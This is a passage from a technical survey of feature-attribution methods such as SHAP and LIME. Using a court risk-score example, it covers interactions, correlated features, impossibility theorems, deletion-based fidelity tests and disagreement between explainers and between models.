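Bordt and von Luxburg use this to give a second definition of the Shapley value, one without coalitions or orders. Feature i receives its own term, half of every pair term it belongs to, a third of every triple term, and so on:

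φ_i = f_i + 1/2 Σ f_ij + 1/3 Σ f_ijk + …

In Version B, 0.10 + 0.30·x1·x2, the two main effects and the interaction are each 0.075 for the defendant with both a missed date and a pending charge. The missed date's attribution is its main effect plus half the interaction, or 0.075 + 0.0375 = 0.1125. For a defendant who missed a date but has no pending charge, the interaction is −0.075, so the missed date's attribution falls to 0.075 − 0.0375 = 0.0375.

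| Defendant | Score | SHAP share of the missed-date entry | Score if that entry were the opposite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| missed date, pending charge | 0.40 | 0.1125 | 0.10 |
| missed date, no pending charge | 0.10 | 0.0375 | 0.10 |
| no missed date, pending charge | 0.10 | −0.1125 | 0.40 |
| neither | 0.10 | −0.0375 | 0.10 |

The problem is in the second row, where the defendant would score 0.10 with or without the missed date, yet SHAP gives the missed date a positive share. SHAP averages two values, a rise of 0.075 if the missed date becomes known first and zero if it becomes known last.

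Plots of SHAP values against a feature often show dots scattered around a curve, and interactions like this one cause the scatter. At "missed date", the plot for Version B has two dots, at 0.1125 and 0.0375, while the plot for Version A has one.

To separate the interactions, Bordt and von Luxburg define *n*-Shapley Values, which assign a number to every group of up to *n* features. If the model contains no interaction among more than *n* features, this explanation recovers every term exactly. The proof requires either the interventional value function or independent features. For Version B, *n* = 2 is enough, and the explanation is 0.175 + 0.075 + 0.075 + 0.075 = 0.40.

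Those terms look nothing like the formula 0.10 + 0.30·x1·x2, which has no term for either mark alone. Both are correct, because the formula can be rewritten as

0.175 + 0.15·(x1 − 0.5) + 0.15·(x2 − 0.5) + 0.30·(x1 − 0.5)·(x2 − 0.5)

and this produces the same four scores. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that every way of writing a model as such a sum corresponds to one value function, and the other way round. The rewritten version corresponds to interventional SHAP. The original formula corresponds to a value function that treats every unknown mark as absent, so it starts from 0.10 and gives each mark 0.15. An analyst who picks a value function has therefore also picked one way of writing the model, whether or not anyone noticed.

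Higher-order interactions, those among more features, take more samples to estimate. The random forest that Bordt and von Luxburg trained on income data relied on interactions among many features at once. They also tried to estimate the interactions in an artificial function that alternates between 0 and 1 like the squares of a multidimensional chessboard. With three interacting features, they got a precise estimate given enough samples. With seven, they could detect the interaction, but even a million samples were too few to estimate its size precisely, and small samples produced lower-order effects that the function does not have.

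### A decisive feature with a share of zero

Half of an interaction term can cancel a feature's own term. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, build small models where this happens and conclude that SHAP scores can mislead. One of them, with its numbers rescaled into court scores, looks like this:

| Missed a date before | Pending charge | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
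| no | no | 0.10 |
| no | yes | 0.50 |
| yes | no | 0.40 |
| yes | yes | 0.40 |

Any defendant who has missed a court date scores 0.40, regardless of anything else on file. So if a defendant also has a pending charge, the missed date alone determines the score. But SHAP attributes 0 to the missed date and 0.05 to the pending charge.

Learning of the missed date first raises the expected score from the average of 0.35 to 0.40, and learning of it last lowers the score from 0.45 to 0.40, so the two changes cancel. In Bordt and von Luxburg's terms, the missed date gets its own term of 0.05 plus half of a pair term of −0.10, which also sum to zero.

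Marques-Silva and colleagues define relevance strictly. They look for the smallest sets of facts that guarantee the prediction, meaning that once those facts are fixed, the model returns the same output whatever values the other features take. A set is smallest if dropping any fact from it would lose the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise. Here the only such set contains just the missed date. By an equivalent test, a feature is relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of facts that could change the output if altered. For this defendant, the score can change only if the missed date does.

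The effect also occurs in models with more than two features. *The Explanation Game* includes a tree, adapted from earlier work by Huang and Marques-Silva, in which two of four features together guarantee the prediction. Both of these features get a score of 0, while the two irrelevant ones get −0.042 and −0.208. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) includes a tree with three features in which the only relevant one gets 0 and the others get 0.083 and −0.5.

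Marques-Silva and colleagues assume that the features are independent and that every combination of their values is equally common. Under these assumptions the conditional and interventional value functions agree, so switching between them would not help. They propose keeping Shapley's formula but replacing the expected prediction with a value function based on the logical definition of an explanation. They also object that, for classifiers, the expected value of a set of class labels has no meaning unless the labels are numbers.

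The SHAP shares in the table above are correct. The defendant's score is 0.05 above the court's average, and under the averaging rule the pending charge accounts for that gap. But the shares mislead a reader who takes zero to mean "this fact did not matter", and Marques-Silva and colleagues point out that earlier work on Shapley explanations proposed that reading. They also claim that the result calls into question thousands of papers that use SHAP, which a few constructed trees can't establish. The trees prove that a decisive feature can have a zero share, but not how often this happens in models that people train.

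### Correlated features, and a dispute about what to be faithful to

Take the model 0.10 + 0.20·x1, which does not use the pending charge at all. Suppose that each fact is true of half the defendants and that the two facts agree in 90% of cases. For the defendant with both marks, the conditional value function, which fills in unknown features from people who share the known ones, has these entries:

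- nothing known: 0.20
- missed date known: 0.30
- pending charge known: 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.28
- both known: 0.30

If the pending charge comes first, it raises the expected score by 0.08, and if it comes last, it adds nothing. Its share is the average, 0.04, and the missed date gets the remaining 0.06. Under the interventional value function, the pending charge gets 0 and the missed date gets 0.10.

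This model is additive, so the example also shows why conditional SHAP needs independent features to recover a model's terms. Bordt and von Luxburg regard this requirement as a purely statistical reason to prefer interventional SHAP, in addition to the causal reason Janzing and colleagues gave.

A 2020 paper by Hugh Chen and colleagues, which Bordt and von Luxburg cite, put the choice into its title: *True to the model or true to the data?* The case for the data is easiest to see when the two facts always agree. Three formulas then give every real defendant the same score:

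| Formula | Interventional shares: missed date, pending charge | Conditional shares: missed date, pending charge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 + 0.20·x1 | 0.10, 0 | 0.05, 0.05 |
| 0.10 + 0.20·x2 | 0, 0.10 | 0.05, 0.05 |
| 0.10 + 0.10·x1 + 0.10·x2 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05 |

The interventional shares differ only because the formulas would give different scores to people who do not exist. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) warn in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that when the data cover only a small part of the possible combinations of feature values, someone can alter a model outside that part and set its interventional shares without changing any real prediction. Conditional shares cannot be manipulated this way, but they do not distinguish a feature the formula uses from one that is only correlated with it. Lu (2025) reviews the arguments for both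 versions in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, a paper on language models, and finds neither more broadly applicable.

No theorem will settle which value function to use, because the two measure different things. A defendant who disputes an entry in the record needs the interventional attribution. The conditional share of 0.04 would suggest that the pending charge is worth disproving, but correcting the record would not change the score under this model. An auditor who wants to know how closely scores track race needs the conditional attribution.

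### Why a share does not tell you which way the score would move

People often want to know how a small change in a feature would affect the score, such as whether it would drop if the defendant were a year older. They can't tell from the sign of age's share, even for a linear model. Suppose risk falls by 0.01 per year of age and the average defendant is 35. A 25-year-old's share for age is −0.01 × (25 − 35) = +0.10, which is positive although each extra year lowers the score. A reader who knows the average age can still work out the weight from the share.

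For richer models, we cannot work back from the attributions in this way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if it satisfies Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy, with the average score as the starting value. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate one-feature terms, each feature gets the share it would get if its term were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

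They treat the user's problem as a test between two hypotheses about the model near one case, for instance that the score rises with age or that it falls. The user sees only the attribution and picks one. Two numbers measure how well this works. Specificity is the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its output,

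specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the attribution altogether and guesses can already reach equality.

If a model has only one feature, completeness forces that feature's share to equal the score minus the average score. Two models that use only age could both give a 30-year-old a score of 0.40 and average 0.30 over the caseload. Around age 30, the score could rise with age in one model and fall in the other, with scores for defendants of other ages keeping the averages equal. Age would still get a share of 0.10 in both. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, for any share and any behaviour near the case, some model in the class has both.

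The exactness result still holds here, because a one-feature model is additive. The SHAP value for age 30 is exactly the height of the age curve at 30 minus the curve's average height. It does not measure the curve's slope at that point.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must take a continuous range of values around the case, and some of the reference cases must lie outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about. Second, the class of models must be able to combine any behaviour near the case with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models do not. As stated, the theorem does not cover boosted trees, because their output is flat between splits, or models with only yes/no features. Bilodeau and colleagues write, however, that the proof would carry over to discrete features with more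 than a few values.

The theorem concerns the worst model in the class, which training may rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues address this objection in two ways. First, they analyze a simple family of curves, a·x^n − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. At x = 1, across a range of reference distributions, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. That family is artificial, but they also ran experiments with small neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one of credit applications. The experiments tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output more than lowering it would, within 10% of the feature's range. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all of the experiments. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better, but there was no way to know in advance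 when they would.

Their example of the harm is a study of clinical trials by Liu and colleagues, which concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a trial's measured survival benefit. Under the theorem, that conclusion does not follow from the values alone.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model again with the feature changed. They give a formula for the case where a user wants to know whether a feature matters at all within a distance δ of its present value. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, then n random trials detect a change of size ε with probability

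1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, five trials already detect it 92% of the time. The cost climbs steeply when many features change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 runs of the model for a detection rate above 90%. With a yes/no fact such as a pending charge, a single run settles the matter.

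### Attributions as approximations, and LIME's kernel width

LIME is designed to describe local behaviour, so Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not apply to it, but it has a different weakness. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight attribution methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, all fit a linear model to the original one. The methods differ in the altered cases they use and in how they measure the error of the fit. LIME and KernelSHAP switch features on and off, other methods add small random amounts to them, and integrated gradients shrinks the whole case towards zero.

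Their "no free lunch" theorem follows from this picture. If an explanation fits well on one set of altered cases, its error on some other set is at least as large as the distance between the original model and the best linear one. In Version B, LIME's line with equal weights is off by 0.075 for all four kinds of defendant, and no line has a smaller worst-case error. With a very narrow kernel, LIME exactly matches the scores of the defendant with both marks and the two people who differ from him by one mark, but it predicts −0.20 for someone with neither mark, whose real score is 0.10.

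If the original model is itself linear, that distance is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere, but the methods still return different results. Han and colleagues tested a linear model that predicts life expectancy from country statistics. The gradient-based methods SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients returned the model's weights, while LIME and KernelSHAP, in the variants tested, returned each weight multiplied by the feature's value. The first list shows the effect of one unit of each feature and the second shows the effect of its whole amount, so a desk officer who compared them for one country might wrongly think that the lists conflicted.

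Bordt and von Luxburg dispute that SHAP belongs in this family. They point out that a Shapley value depends on the coordinates of the case but not on how the model behaves near it, and has no connection with the gradient. Much of the disagreement seems to be about what "local" means. KernelSHAP alters a case by replacing some of the defendant's features with other people's, so it can change a 22-year-old's age to 40 or 55 as readily as to 23. A line fitted to these altered cases approximates the expected score given different sets of facts about the defendant, not the score of someone slightly older. Han and colleagues have a similar reservation about LIME, because a linear function of zeros and ones cannot strictly approximate a model with continuous inputs.

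Garreau and von Luxburg have proved that LIME recovers the coefficients of a linear function, and in that case the choice of kernel width σ is harmless. It is not harmless when features interact. Let w = exp(−1/(2σ²)) be the default software's weight for a case with one changed feature. With two yes/no facts that are independent and each true of half the cases, LIME's coefficient for the missed date comes out, before the software's shrinkage, as

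(effect with a pending charge + w × effect without one) / (1 + w)

In the table where a missed date fixes the score at 0.40, those two effects are −0.10 and +0.30. The coefficients for the defendant with both marks are then:

| Kernel width σ | Missed date | Pending charge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| very large | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1.06 (default for two features) | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 0.10 |
| close to 0 | −0.10 | 0 |

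The sign of the missed date's coefficient depends on a software setting. Only the bottom row matches what would happen to this defendant, whose score would rise from 0.40 to 0.50 without the missed date and would not change without the pending charge. So LIME has the fault that Marques-Silva and colleagues found in SHAP, though here a narrower kernel removes it. With continuous features and a sampled fit, a narrow kernel makes the estimate noisy, because few artificial cases lie close enough to affect it.

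### When an explanation narrows down the model

These results are mostly negative, and they do not show what would make an explanation worth having. Günther and colleagues propose measuring how far an explanation narrows down what the model could be. Before the explanation, a reader knows the model's class, such as decision trees of a certain depth, and its score for one defendant. Many functions in the class fit that score. By this measure, an explanation is informative if the functions it does not rule out form a less complex set.

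They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit noise. To calculate it, one takes n random cases, labels each +1 or −1 by coin toss, and finds the function in the set whose outputs best match the labels. The complexity is the average quality of that match. If it does not drop after an explanation, the functions consistent with that explanation can still behave in almost any way on other cases.

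An explanation can be perfectly faithful without being informative. An example is "The score is 0.40 because the model returns 0.40," which only restates the output.

The two-fact court score is an example of an informative explanation. Suppose a lawyer knows that the facts are independent and each true of half the defendants. For a defendant with both facts true, the lawyer sees a score of 0.40, a starting value of 0.175 and shares of 0.1125 each. Without SHAP, the scores of the other three kinds of defendant could be anything from 0 to 1. The starting value is the average over four equally common kinds, so the other three scores must add up to 4 × 0.175 − 0.40 = 0.30. Equal shares imply that the two kinds with only one fact true have the same score, a. The kind with neither fact true then scores 0.30 − 2a, which can't be negative, so a lies between 0 and 0.15.

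One unknown number remains, down from three. The lawyer can now tell that removing the pending charge would lower the score by between 0.25 and 0.40 (the true figure is 0.30). She can also rule out an additive model, because it would require a = 0.175 and a score of −0.05 for people with neither mark. She cannot read the answer to her question directly from the shares of 0.1125, but she can get fairly close by combining them with what she already knows.

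Günther and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for models that are constant on the cells of a known grid. They also prove that SHAP is informative for single decision trees with a fixed maximum depth if n is large enough. Without a depth limit, SHAP is not informative for any n, because its shares depend only on the average score and on the model's output for people who match the defendant exactly on at least one feature. If the features are continuous, almost nobody does. A deep tree can therefore use tiny leaves that avoid those matches to give any finite sample of other people any scores, without changing the defendant's shares.

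The same proof works for additive models whose terms are trees of unlimited depth. SHAP recovers each term's value exactly, including the value of the age term at the defendant's age. But if the age curve can jump between any two ages, even an exact value at one age gives no information about the value at the next.

Real boosted models have limited depth, but the guarantee for limited depth means very little for a large ensemble, though it is useful for a very small tree. A sum of 1,000 trees of depth 10 can be rewritten as one tree with a depth of up to 10,000. The proof for limited depth K uses at least 2^K sample points, which for K = 10,000 is a number with more than 3,000 digits.

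Other methods show the same pattern. A gradient fully determines a linear model, but it reveals nothing useful about an arbitrary smooth function, because the slope can change sharply between nearby points. It becomes informative if the slope is limited and cannot change too fast. Counterfactual explanations need a limit on how fast the output can change. Günther and colleagues informally conjecture that a model must already be simple if it has useful explanations of this kind for every case.

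They also describe two ways to make explanations informative for models that are not simple overall. The owner can disclose a property of the model, such as a cap on its depth or on how fast the score changes with age. Or the owner can guarantee that the explanation stays nearly the same for every case within a certain distance. They prove that a gradient with such a guarantee is informative even over a class of models where the gradient alone is not. Someone with access to the model must then verify the guarantee.

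This standard is arguably wrong for a defendant, who may not care how the model scores other people. From "Without the pending charge your score would be 0.10", he learns how the charge affected his score, even if he learns little about the rest of the formula. The objection is reasonable when an explanation serves one person's appeal, but weaker when a court relies on explanations to judge whether the tool is sound, because that judgement concerns cases nobody has looked at yet.

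### Which questions an attribution can answer

The conditions depend on the question, and for several questions another run of the model is simpler than any attribution.

| Question about the model | When an attribution answers it | Otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What does this feature's own term contribute, compared with its average? | Interventional SHAP, if the model is additive on the scale that SHAP divides | Read or plot the term, if the owner discloses the model |
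| Which combinations of features contribute? | *n*-Shapley Values, if n is at least the size of the largest interaction and the sample is large enough | Score every combination, if there are only a few yes/no features |
| Why is this score above or below the average? | SHAP, with the reference cases and the value function stated; with interactions, the split is a convention | Compare the case directly with a typical one |
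| Do scores follow a characteristic that the formula leaves out? | Conditional SHAP, if someone has modelled the dependence between features well; a share does not prove that the formula uses the feature | Compare scores between groups |
| What would the score be if this entry were different? | SHAP or LIME if the model is linear and the user knows how each scales its numbers; LIME with a very narrow kernel for yes/no features | Change the entry and run the model again |
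| Would a small increase raise or lower the score? | The gradient, if the model is smooth and the change small enough; SHAP gives no guarantee for rich models | Run the model at several nearby values |
| Does this fact settle the output whatever the others are? | Neither SHAP nor LIME in general | Search for the smallest set of facts that guarantees the output |
| What does this explanation reveal about other cases? | Any of these methods, if the owner guarantees a suitable limit on the model's complexity | Ask for the model, or for a guarantee about nearby cases |

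## What tests on trained models show about attributions

Only experiments can show how often attributions mislead in practice. Researchers explain models for which they already know the right explanation, alter the features that an explanation ranks highest, measure how closely LIME's linear approximation fits the model, and compare explanations across methods and models. In the most thorough of the deletion studies below, LIME and SHAP did far better than chance at identifying the features a model relies on. Their scores beyond that depend largely on what the tester counts as the right explanation.

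### Models with a known answer

In a known-answer test, researchers invent a formula, generate data from it, train a model on the data, and compare each attribution with an answer they can work out exactly.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, trained a neural network on about four million invented cases with three inputs. A case counted as positive if

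0.5·sin(πx1/2) + 0.25·sin(πx2/2) + 0.125·sin(πx3/2) > 0.6

The network learned this rule almost perfectly. To get the right answer for a case, the researchers lowered one input by a hundredth of its range, ran the network again and recorded the change in its output. They used the network instead of the rule because an explanation should describe what the model does, even where the model has learned something wrong.

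On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the plain gradient scored 0.980. LORE, which also studies a model's behaviour around one case, scored 0.784. Integrated gradients scored 0.642, Kernel SHAP 0.601 and LIME 0.560.

The gradient had an advantage because it measures the effect of a tiny change, which is what the test counted as the right answer. Kernel SHAP, as set up in the test, measured what each input adds compared with an input of zero. Its low score confirms that SHAP is a poor guide to small changes, as Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem suggests, but does not show that it measures the difference from zero incorrectly.

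A method's test result can depend entirely on which attribution the tester counts as correct. One example is the defendant with both a missed date and a pending charge, under the court score in which any missed date fixes the result at 0.40. A tester who judges by changing one feature at a time would give all the credit to the missed date. SHAP gives it all to the pending charge, so it would score zero on that test. A tester who used the Shapley value as the correct answer would give SHAP a perfect score.

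Some benchmarks score attributions against the formula that generated the data, so the scores mix the explainer's errors with the model's. In *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which uses synthetic tables with 20 features, LIME and SHAP matched the formula less well when it was not linear. Part of that drop may have come from networks that learned the nonlinear formulas imperfectly. *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) assigns each formula one list of feature importances for all cases, and LIME scored 0.993 on one formula and 0.000 on another. A single list can't be right for every case if features interact, as they do in Version B.

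### Altering the top-ranked features

Nobody knows the correct attributions for a real court's boosted trees, so researchers often use deletion instead. They replace the features that an explanation ranks highest with a neutral value, run the model again, and measure how far the prediction moves. If the explanation has found the features that matter, the prediction should move further than when they replace features at random. As Sarpong and Commey point out, the test requires only the model, though its result depends on the replacement value.

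Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, ran such a test on records of 5,964 shipments of medicines and test kits to 38 countries. Their six models (a logistic regression, three neural networks, a random forest and boosted trees) predicted from 47 features whether a shipment went by air or by truck or ship. This is how far the predicted probability moved, in percentage points, after they replaced five features:

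| Replacement value | SHAP's top five | LIME's top five | Five at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The feature's average | 18.3 | 16.3 | 4.7 |
| A value drawn from the real shipments | 19.3 | 17.9 | 5.9 |

Replacing SHAP's five top-ranked features with their averages reversed 22.5% of the predictions, compared with 5.2% for random features. Even the model least affected by replacing SHAP's or LIME's top features was affected more than any model was by replacing random ones.

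This is good evidence that both methods find features the models use, but random choice is a weak baseline. Balfaqih and Arief note that most of the 47 features barely matter in any of the models, so five features drawn at random will mostly be unimportant. The test also ignores the size and sign of each share. A chart with the right five features in the wrong order, and with every sign reversed, would get the same result once all five were removed.

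Features that can stand in for each other cause a different problem. Suppose a court score is 0.40 if the defendant has a missed court date, a pending charge, or both, and 0.10 if he has neither. For a defendant with both, deleting either one alone leaves the score at 0.40. A test that deletes one feature at a time would therefore count both as irrelevant, although deleting them together lowers the score to 0.10. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, treats single deletion and the deletion of a growing set of features as separate tests.

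Researchers also disagree about whether a test should delete the top features or keep only those. "Comprehensiveness" measures how much of the prediction is lost when they are deleted, and "sufficiency" measures how much remains when only they are kept. In the either-mark score, the missed date is sufficient, but deleting it has no effect. In Version B, deleting it removes the whole 0.30, but keeping it alone leaves only 0.10. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proves that these two criteria, and a third called infidelity, can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. A claim that one method is "more faithful" than another is therefore incomplete without the criterion used.

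### A fidelity score that stays flat

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, audited explanations of models that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar. They had 253 records with 83 features each, and ran the audit on 30 test cases. For each case they replaced the top k features with averages and calculated

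fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k)| / |f(x)|

With boosted trees, fidelity was about 0.62 whether the audit masked 3 features or 82, and whether SHAP or LIME had ranked them. This means the prediction changed by about 38% of its value each time. Perhaps the top three features accounted for the whole change, in which case both methods succeeded, or perhaps masking any three features would have had the same effect. A comparison with a random ranking would have distinguished these explanations, but the audit compares only SHAP and LIME.

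Ralinirina and colleagues blame the model's overconfidence. Its probabilities were always close to 0 or 1, and the researchers argue that removing features then shifts the output by a roughly constant fraction, whichever features are removed. For some cases, SHAP returned zero for every feature, so there was no ranking to test. The model's AUC on test data was 0.992, so a high AUC does not guarantee a usable explanation.

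The audit also shows how easily such scores can be misread. Under the printed formula, a fidelity of 1 means that masking the top features did not change the prediction, yet the paper treats high fidelity as good. For the neural network, masking LIME's top three features changed the prediction by less than 2%, while masking SHAP's changed it by 16%. SHAP had therefore found the more influential features. LIME still got the higher "Trust Score", 0.812 against 0.729, because half of that score is fidelity.

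### Cases that never occur

A basic weakness of deletion tests is that they run the model on cases that could not exist. About one in eight of the freight shipments went to Nigeria, so replacing the yes/no entry for Nigeria with its average creates a shipment that goes one-eighth to Nigeria. The training data contained nothing like it, so the prediction may change because the input is strange rather than because the feature was important.

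This is why Balfaqih and Arief repeated the test with values from real shipments, and the second row of the table shows that their result held. They acknowledge that this only partly fixes the problem, because the new test draws each feature's value separately and so can assign one shipment to two countries.

Researchers have proposed other repairs:

- Plausible fill-ins: a second model generates realistic values for the deleted features. The fill-ins are then only as good as that model.
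- Weighting: *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) keeps the altered cases but multiplies each prediction by a score for how ordinary the case looks.
- Retraining: the tester removes the top features from the data and trains the model again. As Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, object, people often need explanations for models they have no access to. The retrained model is also a different model, and it may recover the lost information from correlated features that the original ignored.

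In tests on image models, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the replacement values that erase information most thoroughly also push the input furthest from real data. Using a generative model to fill in the removed parts did not resolve this trade-off.

A test can also share assumptions with the method it evaluates. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compares LIME, Kernel SHAP and Feature Ablation on 32 datasets with logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees. Feature Ablation replaces each feature with its average and reports the change in the prediction, so it is nearly a deletion test itself. One of the paper's measures scores, from −1 to 1, how closely the attributions track the changes that deletion causes. On cases that all the models classified correctly, Feature Ablation averaged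 between 0.81 and 0.94 across the paper's performance groups, Kernel SHAP between 0.28 and 0.57, and LIME between −0.08 and 0.28.

Pereira and colleagues attribute Feature Ablation's near-perfect scores to this shared logic. When they instead removed features in order of rank and tracked how the prediction fell, the three methods scored almost the same. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), a benchmark of methods and tests, likewise finds that a method can score better or worse on a test because of how the method and the test are built.

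Interventional SHAP has a similar advantage in deletion tests that replace deleted features with values drawn from the overall data, because it fills in missing features the same way. These tests therefore cannot show whether that is the right way to fill them in.

### How well LIME's line fits

The usual measure of LIME's fit is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs, across the artificial cases, that LIME's line accounts for. With the cases weighted equally, the line has an R² of 1 for Version A and 0.67 for Version B.

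When any missed date sets the score to 0.40, the fitted line has an R² of 0.56, even though it gives the decisive feature the wrong sign for the defendant with both marks.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest of 200 trees on American census data to predict whether people earned over $50,000, then used LIME to explain its predictions for 120 people. LIME's local approximations had a median R² of 0.545, and 20% fell below 0.5. Turning on LIME's default setting, which sorts continuous features into bins, raised the median to about 0.62. The better fit came from using age bands instead of age, so the two medians describe different kinds of explanation.

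A low R² is a useful warning that LIME's explanation fits the model poorly, but a high R² shows only that it fits on the artificial cases LIME drew. SHAP has no comparable check, because its attributions add up to the prediction whichever value function the analyst picks.

### Reruns, small changes and recoded ages

LIME and KernelSHAP both rely on random samples, so running either twice on the same case gives slightly different numbers. Patel began by measuring this variation and compared all other results against it. As a share of the whole explanation, LIME's figure for age varied about five times as much between reruns as KernelSHAP's.

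Studies that change the case slightly, instead of rerunning it, differ on which method is steadier. Pereira and colleagues found LIME the steadiest of their three methods under small changes and Kernel SHAP the least steady on average. Ralinirina and colleagues found SHAP steadier than LIME on random forests and boosted trees. Sampling is a likely reason for the difference, because Ralinirina and colleagues used TreeSHAP, which takes no samples, for those models, whereas Pereira and colleagues gave Kernel SHAP 200 samples on datasets that averaged more than 90 features. Steadiness is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that returned the same list for everybody would be perfectly steady.

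Attributions also depend on how the builder represents a feature. The builder can record age in years or in bands, as Jung and colleagues' points score does. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, trained boosted trees on census records of 46,144 people in Virginia and explained their predictions with SHAP. Putting age into bands moved its rank among the features by up to 20 places for some people. Where age had ranked first, it often dropped by three to five places.

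Hwang and colleagues retrained the model for each coding of the features in those experiments, so some of the shift in attributions reflects a new model. But in one example they kept the model fixed, and a person's age still fell from first to fifth in the attribution ranking. They also show that a model's owner can arrange for attributions to hide what the model uses.

Patel kept the forest fixed and replaced each age in its input with the midpoint of its age band. SHAP's share for age changed by 2.4 to 59 times its rerun noise, depending on the bands. LIME's changed by more than its rerun noise in only two of the six ways of banding age, both of which used three bands. The overall feature ranking hardly changed, and the top three features typically stayed the same. The banding would therefore mislead readers who compare the size of age's share with another feature's, though readers who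 use the chart only as a shortlist would not notice a change.

Patel proves that for KernelSHAP, banding age before it enters a fixed model is the same as explaining the model for a person of the banded age, compared with other people of banded ages. The shares therefore changed because the inputs changed, not because of an error in SHAP. With the coarsest bands, the forest received an age of 29 for everyone under about 41. Yet the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, so a check on the predictions alone would have missed most of the change in shares.

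### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues coined the term "disagreement problem" for cases where two methods explain the same prediction differently. They interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work, and 21 had met such cases. Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, since LIME and SHAP use different scales. They cared whether the methods chose the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs.

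Krishna and colleagues used these answers to build six measures of agreement. Four compare the top features by which ones appear, their position, their sign, or their position and sign together. The other two compare the order of any features the user selects.

They then tested six methods on several models, including a neural network trained on records of 4,937 defendants with seven features each. The network predicted whether COMPAS would rate a defendant as high or low risk, so the explanations describe the network and not COMPAS itself. Of the 15 pairs of methods, 10 ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on a set of loan applications with 20 features, and they disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression.

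Much of the disagreement between methods arises because they measure different things. Plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed closely with a method that multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. This fits Han and colleagues' distinction between a feature's effect per unit and the effect of its whole amount.

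In the freight study, SHAP gave the quantity shipped a positive share in most models for one air shipment of test kits to Nigeria, while LIME gave it a negative coefficient. Balfaqih and Arief explain that both can be right, because SHAP compared this quantity with other shipments' and LIME measured the local slope. A logistics officer who saw both charts could easily draw opposite conclusions from them.

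Two methods can therefore disagree without either having failed, and they can agree because they share the same mistake. Agreement between explainers can even be a goal of training, as in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023). In practice, users have no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations of the COMPAS network, the practitioners relied on rules of thumb, such as a favourite method, or admitted to not knowing what to do in 86% of their responses.

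### When models disagree

Explanations can also differ because the models themselves differ. Balfaqih and Arief trained each of their models 20 times on different random splits of the data and compared SHAP's top five features. They measured overlap as the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either list, so two lists with three features in common score 3/7, or 0.43. The average overlap between retrained copies was 0.80 for the boosted trees, 0.76 for the random forest and 0.38 for a small neural network.

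The average overlap between different types of model was 0.44, though their average accuracies all lay between 83.3% and 86.8%. The logistic regression and the smaller networks relied heavily on the destination country, while the tree models and the largest network relied more on quantity, price and weight. Correlations over all 47 features were much higher, from 0.83 to 0.98, but mainly because the models ignored the same features.

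Miscalculated shares are unlikely to explain why the models rank features differently. For the logistic regression, SHAP's estimates matched the exact values almost perfectly. In the deletion test, each model also depended on the features ranked highest for it. Balfaqih and Arief conclude that the models really work differently, and advise acting only on features that rank at the top in all of them.

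A court that retrains its tool on new cases faces the same problem. A defendant could return with an unchanged record and get the same score but a different list of reasons, even if each list is faithful to the model that produced it.

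## How models are built to be readable

If a model's whole rule fits on one page, nobody has to pick a value function or a kernel width to explain it. The difficulty moves to the fitting stage, where the builder needs a rule that is both short and accurate. Most of the methods below search for the model that minimises

error on past cases + λ × size

where λ is the price of one more feature, rule or branch. If λ is zero, the model can grow for as long as growth reduces the error. If λ is very large, the best model is a single prediction for everybody.

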